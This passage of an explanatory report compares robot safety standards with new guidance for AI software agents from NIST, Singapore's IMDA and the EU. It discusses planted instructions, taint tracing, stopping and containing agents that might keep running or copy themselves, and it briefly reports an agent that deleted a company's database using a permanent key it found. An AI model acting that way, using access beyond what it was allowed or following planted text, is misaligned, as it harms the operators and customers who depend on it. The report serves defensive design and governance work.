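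They recommend fairly traditional remedies, such as certifying a robot for a particular setting like a hospital ward or an outdoor loading dock, rather than for general use, and adding independent "guardian" monitors outside the neural network. The palletising robot's integrator did much the same by declaring a use and fitting a gate switch. These recommendations come from people who start from the newest robots, so they give some support to the engineers who want a defined context.

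They also argue that a single certification can't cover a robot that keeps learning after it goes into service. That is a real difficulty, but it is separate from generality, because a robot that takes any request can run on a model with fixed parameters, and a robot with only one job can keep learning to improve its grip.

### Software agents that operate equipment

Another way to test the explanation is to connect a software agent to physical machines. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic released the Model Hardware Standard, a common way to connect AI agents to laboratory and factory equipment, as a research preview (Forlini, 2026). Unlike ISO 10218, it mainly specifies how devices and agents communicate.

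Each device gets a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" for that device. The device's owner adds facts missing from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm, by writing them in ordinary language or answering an agent's questions. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the agent can measure, what it can adjust and which safety limits apply.

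Anthropic describes several early trials. In one, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used an agent to run a series of dilution experiments about three times faster than before. In another, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to the Claude model that some errors came from foam in protein samples, not software bugs. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight.

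An agent with access to equipment can act on the physical world, but it still has no fixed function or readable logic. Zhu and Cai warn against treating the Model Hardware Standard as more than an interface. Anthropic and its partners supplied the demonstrations, and there was no independent programme to test conformance. A shared driver can pass on safety limits but can't check whether they are correct.

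Suppose a researcher enters a heater's limit as 140, meaning degrees Fahrenheit, and the driver reads it as Celsius. The agent could then heat a sample to 140 °C instead of 60 °C without exceeding the limit in the file. A thermal cut-out wired into the heater and set to 70 °C would still switch it off. Zhu and Cai therefore want device descriptions to include units and calibration data, and they want interlocks and emergency stops that don't depend on the model.

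They also want drivers to declare which commands are safe to repeat, because an agent that loses its connection may not know whether a command got through. Sending "set the temperature to 60" twice has the same effect as sending it once, but sending "add 5 millilitres" twice adds 10 millilitres.

One of Anthropic's examples suggests a safer way to use an agent with equipment. Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam moved, and repeated this until it could write a script for the alignment. The script then aligned the laser without running the model at each step. An engineer could read, test and approve such a script for that one job. Using the approved script restores the fixed function and the readable logic, provided the agent can't change it afterwards.

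### What a body contributes

A body gives engineers limits they can rely on without understanding the controller. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) points out that a vehicle can't brake faster than its speed, mass and the road allow, however sophisticated its AI. Engineers can turn such facts into limits on speed, force or stopping distance, monitor the machine continuously, and trigger a fallback when it gets too close to a limit.

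The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets a lower safety requirement for a new class of robots, Class I, based on three physical limits. A Class I robot weighs at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at most 250 millimetres per second. Even with its whole mass moving at that speed, it would carry only about 0.3 joules of energy, roughly as much as a 1-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from 3 centimetres. It needs four seconds to travel a metre, so a person can usually step aside. Because the possible harm is smaller, Class I robots can meet safety integrity level (SIL) 1 where larger robots need SIL 2.

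A body also limits a machine's reach and how easily it can be duplicated. A robot arm bolted to the floor can only hit people near it, and doubling the damage it can do requires buying a second arm. An agent with a command line can affect any connected computer for which it finds a key, and starting another copy takes one command. Robots that share a model lose some of this protection because one faulty update could reach thousands of them overnight, though each robot can still only hit people near it.

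Companies can impose numerical limits on software agents too. Zhu and Cai list rate and cost limits among the ordinary parts of a harness, and the table compares these with a robot's force limit.

| Limit | What it restricts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Force of a robot arm | How hard the arm can push someone | The arm is holding something sharp |
| An agent's spending | How much money it can pay out | It promises a customer a large discount by email |
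| Emails per hour | How many people it can mislead before somebody notices | A single email contains dangerous advice |
| Records changed per job | How much an employee has to repair | The one changed address sends a photocopier to a thief |

A spending cap is the closest equivalent to a robot's force limit, because it limits the loss directly. The number of emails an agent sends is a poor measure of harm. Researchers can measure how much pressure hurts a hand and use the result in every factory, but nobody can produce a similar figure for emails.

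Force limits have the same weakness when the harm comes from a robot's choice rather than its movement. According to ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore, a robot called DigiRob helps deliver medication in Singapore's nursing homes. Such a robot could hand a resident someone else's tablets while staying within every limit on speed and force. That mistake is very similar to choosing the wrong Halvorsen.

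The location of a limit matters too. Every powered movement of a robot arm goes through its motors, so a limit there applies whether a program, a fault or an attacker causes the movement. A spending cap in an agent's harness applies only to that agent. If the rental company runs 20 copies, each with a cap of 1,500 euros a day, it can lose 30,000 euros a day. The company should put the cap on the bank account that all the payments come from, and keep the agents from changing it.

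Software also lacks the natural slowness of a heavy machine, but a delay like Railway's 48-hour wait can partly make up for that.

### Which failures come from which cause

The comparison below separates the effects of using a general-purpose model from the effects of working in software. It compares a robot that takes any request but acts only through its own body with a narrow software agent that only changes customers' addresses.

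| Problem | General-purpose robot | Narrow software agent | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts can't list the jobs in advance | Yes | No | Generality |
| Nobody can read why the model chose an action | Yes | Yes | Learning from data |
| Planted text can redirect the system | Yes, if an attacker can put text in front of its camera | Yes, if it reads emails from strangers | Both, since the model can treat any text as an instruction and the network delivers it cheaply |
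| No instrument detects every departure from the intended conditions | Yes, though it can measure some, such as a slippery floor | Yes, though it can check some, such as an email's length | Both |
| Other programs or valid credentials remain after a stop | Rarely | Yes, unless the harness prevents it | Software |
| One command can affect thousands of people | Rarely | Yes, unless the harness prevents it | Software |

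The missing body explains much of the difficulty of stopping an agent and limiting the damage, but not the unfinished hazard analysis, because the general-purpose robot has the same problem. Neither the missing body nor the model's generality causes the unreadable logic, since even a small neural network with one job can be impossible to read. General-purpose models do make this problem worse, because testers have many more situations to cover.

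These causes call for different remedies. Limiting a humanoid to carrying boxes would make its hazard analysis manageable, as a narrow job does for the operations agent. But the company would still have to cancel the agent's credentials after stopping it, and the humanoid's owner would still need a way to switch it off without it falling on someone.

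## Which old requirements do the new standards for agents keep?

An engineer who connects an agent to a heater can protect the heater with an ordinary thermal cut-out. Standards bodies and governments are now writing separate rules for agents that work only in software. These rules keep most of the robotics-era requirements, but some replace the declaration of intended use with limits on what the agent can access. Most of the new material comes from computer security.

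### Few of the documents are binding

NIST, the US standards institute, started a programme for agents on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: supporting standards that industry writes, supporting open protocols, and researching agent security and identity. The resulting guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), but the law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators' expectations and procurement rules.

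The identity work began with a draft concept paper. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, mostly ask companies questions, and they plan to turn the answers into a practical guide. A more concrete US document followed in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and the agencies say the practices may also suit companies that deploy them. (The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI".)

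Singapore has the most complete guidance for a business like the rental company. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for agents in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's launch statement, adds that IMDA is preparing guidelines for testing agents.

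Only the European Union has binding requirements behind its standards. The AI Act sets the requirements for high-risk systems, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards that explain how to meet them. Neither the Act nor the drafts use "agent" as a category. The drafts most relevant to agents cover risk management (prEN 18228), logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1), and cybersecurity (prEN 18282). A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, links the other three.

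In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues reported that only the quality management draft had completed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of the year and had agreed to skip a final vote on six of the most delayed drafts. A provider that follows one of these standards gains no legal presumption of compliance until the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal.

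ISO and IEC are addressing agents mostly by revising general AI standards. They are amending their AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and expect to add definitions for agents. Their guidance on AI cybersecurity, ISO/IEC 27090, became a final draft in March 2026. It covers planted instructions and agents that gain extra privileges through chains of tools, but because it is guidance, it has no requirements that an assessor could test.

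The testing company UL Solutions uses UL 3115 to certify products that contain AI. UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", a document UL writes before a consensus standard exists. Certification is voluntary and keeps the traditional arrangement in which an outside body examines a particular product.

### Defined use and bounded operation

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) comes closest to the robot integrator's first step. It tells organisations to decide whether a use suits an agent, and warns that an ordinary program with fixed steps may be better for some uses. It also separates the factors that make a mistake more harmful, such as access to personal data and actions that are hard to reverse, from those that make one more likely, such as a complex task or exposure to the open web.

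One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can apply this to a broad job. Dayos, an automation company, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. The company first scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
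| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the person who made the request confirms |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changes to live systems, security or permissions | Nothing |

This is hazard analysis by type of job, and it works because Dayos could list the types. The scoring can still miss hazards. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but withdrawing access doesn't bring back data that somebody has already copied. If a thief is using an employee's account, the thief also confirms the request. A reviewer checks a sample of these cases biweekly, which may be too late.

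European law keeps the traditional defined use by requiring providers to document a system's intended purpose and assess foreseeable misuse. The US documents rely on it less. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving an agent instructions that state the scope of its task and any limits. These instructions define the use for one job and are written when the job starts, so no assessor can examine them beforehand.

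Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent only the access it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The same difficulty stopped the guideword analysis of the operations agent, though that analysis concerned hazards rather than permissions. If nobody knows which jobs the agent will be given, the company has to grant access for all of them in advance or decide job by job.

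All of these efforts treat bounded operation as a matter of restricting the agent's tools, data and network connections, and contain little about describing its surroundings. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted network addresses, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. They tell organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Nannini and colleagues conclude that the AI Act requires limits the model can't get around. For example, an agent that summarises email can read the inbox but has no tool for sending or deleting messages. They report that the European cybersecurity draft uses a similar example and flags open-ended code execution as a risk.

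### Stopping, logging and oversight

The AI Act keeps the stop function almost word for word. Its article on human oversight calls for a stop button, or something similar, that stops a high-risk system in a safe state. That suits a palletising arm, but for an agent halfway through a database migration, the provider would first have to design a safe state, and the Act contains no guidance on how to do that.

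NIST, NSA and CISA are more specific about what organisations should do before and after stopping an agent. They want organisations to build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, to rehearse incidents, and to identify how an agent could keep running or copy itself elsewhere. After a shutdown, the organisation should verify and strengthen its containment before letting the agent resume. One thing to look for would be a program that still runs every night after the agent has been shut down.

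The agencies' definition of an incident is narrower than a robot engineer's would be. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. The deletion of PocketOS's database would probably count. Changing the wrong Halvorsen's address probably wouldn't, because the agent was trying to do its assigned job with a permitted tool. A company that recorded only control incidents would therefore miss the most common kind of mistake. Robot standards start from the harm, whether or not the machine escaped control. The agencies do include near misses, as IEEE P7009.1 may.

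Every document keeps the logging requirement. An industrial recorder has to record what the machine did, and Booth and colleagues want an agent's log to show both what the agent did and who authorised it. They ask how to make the log tamper-proof and how to trace each action back to a person's approval.

Human oversight has changed more, because nobody expects a person to watch an agent continuously. IMDA recommends approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, and regular checks on whether the approvers are still paying attention. Companies can monitor how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. If checking a change means comparing an email with two records, which takes a minute, but an employee approves each one after four seconds, the company knows the approvals provide little oversight.

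NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) compares the problem to an attack in which thieves send so many login prompts that the victim eventually taps "approve". It mentions a remedy AI companies are developing, an approved "flight plan" for the agent's actions. If a person approves the plan for a whole job and the harness blocks any departure from it, the plan acts as a declaration of intended use for that job. This would work well for the address change but poorly for an investigation, because the agent can't plan its later steps until it sees the results of earlier ones.

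Approval also delays work. Nannini and colleagues propose that the harness hold back only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. Suppose an employee asks the operations agent to change Halvorsen's address, confirm the change and order toner. If the address change needs approval, the confirmation has to wait, but the toner order can go ahead. A robot cell's gate switch stops everything in the cell, which is simpler and safer, but a company that stopped all of an agent's work for every approval would soon be tempted to require fewer approvals.

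They also cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing. An employee who has four seconds for each approval is in that position.

ISO/IEC 42105, the draft guidance on human oversight that went to a ballot in November 2025, keeps an older assumption. Nannini and colleagues criticise the draft for assuming a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer. An agent that passes work to other agents may present only the final result, after the important decisions have been made.

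### What each document keeps

The table compares four of these efforts with the robotics-era requirements. The European column combines the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with the draft standards. Nannini and colleagues inferred much of the drafts' content from the Act's requirements, because most of the drafts were still confidential at the time.

| Requirement | Booth and colleagues (NIST identity project) | NIST, NSA and CISA | IMDA | AI Act and European drafts |
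|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | The Act is binding, the standards are voluntary |
| Defined use | Absent | Changed: a task scope for each job | Kept | Kept |
| Bounded operation | Changed: limits on access | Changed: limits on access and network connections | Changed: limits on tools and systems | Changed: limits on privileges, outside the model |
| Stop function | Changed: cancelling the agent's keys | Kept, with a containment check before restarting | Changed: a person can pause the agent in some arrangements | Kept |
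| Logging | Changed: tied to the agent's identity and a person's approval | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Human oversight | Changed: approvals tied to a named person | Changed: monitoring, with staff trained to respond | Changed: approval at checkpoints, with checks on the approvers | Kept, in proportion to the risk |
| Independent assessment | Absent | Kept, as a recommendation | Changed: the organisation tests its own agent | Changed: required for some products, while most providers in sensitive areas assess themselves |
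| Monitoring after release | Absent | Kept, and extended to testing the monitors | Kept, with a gradual introduction | Kept |

Independent assessment is the weakest of the old requirements in the new standards, even though buyers can check less about an agent themselves than they can about a robot.

The European drafts also resemble robot standards in whom they protect. The quality management draft deals with risks to people outside the provider, as a robot standard deals with risks to people near the arm. ISO/IEC 42001, a popular international standard for managing AI, deals with risks to the organisation that uses it. According to Nannini and colleagues, a company therefore can't use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a substitute for following the European draft.

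### Identity and delegated authority

When a robot arm drops a carton, it is easy to tell which arm did it, because each arm is bolted to the floor of one cell. A database, however, identifies users only by their login. If an employee gives the operations agent their own password, the database records the agent's changes as the employee's, and nobody can later tell the two apart. Robot standards have no counterpart to this problem, although the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 does cover cybersecurity.

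NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The agent then acts with *delegated authority*, meaning it uses part of someone else's rights while remaining identifiable as an agent.

1. The employee logs in and asks for the address change.
2. The harness requests an access token from the company's login server. The token names both the employee and the agent, allows one address change in the customer database, and expires after ten minutes.
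3. The agent's tool call carries the token. The database checks it, makes the change and records that the agent acted on behalf of that employee.

Companies can already do most of this with OAuth 2.0, an established standard for issuing access tokens. NIST considers such standards a good starting point. It blames many current problems on companies that skip them because a permanent key is quicker to set up. Anyone who finds a permanent key can use it, as PocketOS's agent did. A token that expired after ten minutes and worked only for managing web addresses would have been useless to that agent.

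A newer technique ties the token to a secret that only the rightful program holds, so a copied token doesn't work on its own. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. In October, it followed the August article with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Delegation must also prevent people from using rights that only the agent has. Suppose a trainee may read customer records but not change them, while the agent's account may do both. The trainee could then change a record by asking the agent to do it. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's actions must never exceed the rights of the person who made the request. The harness should therefore grant each job only the rights that the person and the agent both have, so the agent could only read records when working for the trainee.

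The same rule should apply when the agent passes work to a second agent. If the first agent may read all customer records and change one, and the second only has to look up a postcode, the second should receive permission to read only one record. Protocols for narrowing permissions at each handoff are still in development. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes discussions at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Two existing working groups dealt with identity, and an exploratory session covered delegation and how to trace what agents do.

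Flanagan also asks how identifying an agent affects the people it acts for. If the operations agent's token names the employee on every website the agent visits, outside companies learn who is looking for what. The token could instead name only the rental company, which would record in its own log which employee the agent was acting for.

Identity is harder to establish outside a company. NIST's project leaves out agents from untrusted sources for now. A shop's website may not be able to tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one.

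These measures establish who acted and with whose permission, but not whether the action was right. The agent could present a valid token, stay within its limits and still change the address of the wrong person named Halvorsen.

### Planted instructions

Planted instructions are the other main subject with no counterpart in robot standards. Booth and colleagues ask how to prevent planted instructions from working and how to limit the damage when they do work. The second question is more useful to a designer because it covers the cases where prevention fails.

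A company can limit the damage by reducing the agent's privileges according to how much it trusts the agent's input. Nannini and colleagues list this among the engineering requirements they derive from the AI Act. IMDA recommends a related method called taint tracing, in which engineers map how untrusted data moves through the system. The company could combine the two for the operations agent. When the harness adds a customer's email to the context, it marks the job as tainted and withdraws the command line. If the model then outputs a note to store, the harness marks the note too, so a job that reads it three months later also loses the command line.

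This restriction protects against hostile instructions that nobody has recognised as hostile, because it depends on where the text came from, not what it means. The drawback is that nearly every job at the rental company involves a customer's email, so the agent would hardly ever have its full set of tools. A company that accepted this would in practice have narrowed the agent's job. An attack survey cited by Nannini and colleagues also found that current defences don't prevent an agent from doing harm with permissions it legitimately holds.

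The standards bodies haven't settled how attacks relate to accidents. NIST, NSA and CISA count an action that results from a planted instruction as "instructed", so they don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. That helps researchers study what agents do unprompted. But a company needs one list covering both attacks and accidents, because a customer whose data has leaked suffers the same harm either way. NIST (2026) has published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce their effects, with comments open until 18 December. A shared vocabulary would help, because ISO and IEC, the European standards bodies and the telecommunications body ETSI are all writing about AI cybersecurity, and Nannini and colleagues found no published comparison of their requirements.

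### Will the European standards be adequate for agents?

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, concluded that the European standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", as quoted by Nannini and colleagues. A policy committee of the computing association ACM has raised similar concerns about oversight.

Supporters of technology-neutral rules reply that the standards already cover agents. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy" and its influence on physical or virtual environments, and an agent clearly fits that definition. According to Nannini and colleagues, legislators deliberately created no separate category for agents because they wanted to avoid rewriting the law whenever the technology changed. The risk management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous a system is. A duty to resist attacks likewise applies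 to an agent's tools, although it doesn't mention them.

The reply is right that the Act covers providers of recruitment agents, even though the Act's text doesn't contain the word "agent". But Nannini and colleagues also supply evidence for the critics. The main surveys of attacks on agents appeared after the cybersecurity draft had been written, and the working documents didn't yet reflect them. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents or their use of tools. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't meet the Act's requirements. This supports both sides, because the Act applies to such agents but nobody has shown how a provider could comply.

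Machinery law is as general as the AI Act, but its standards specify how to stop a machine and measure the result. If the AI Act's standards only repeat that a person must be able to interrupt the system, a provider can comply by ending the agent's loop. An assessor would have no basis for preferring a provider that instead cancelled every credential the agent could reach.

A separate standard for agents might go out of date before it was finished, which is a good reason to keep the main requirements technology-neutral. The committees could attach tests for agents and revise those more often. One test could stop an agent mid-job and check whether anything it started is still running. This would test the general duty to stop safely, as a stopping-time test does for a robot.

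Even good European standards would leave many agents uncovered, because the Act's rules on oversight, logging and cybersecurity apply only to high-risk uses. The rental company could give its agent access to 4,000 customer records and a command line without having to meet any of those rules.
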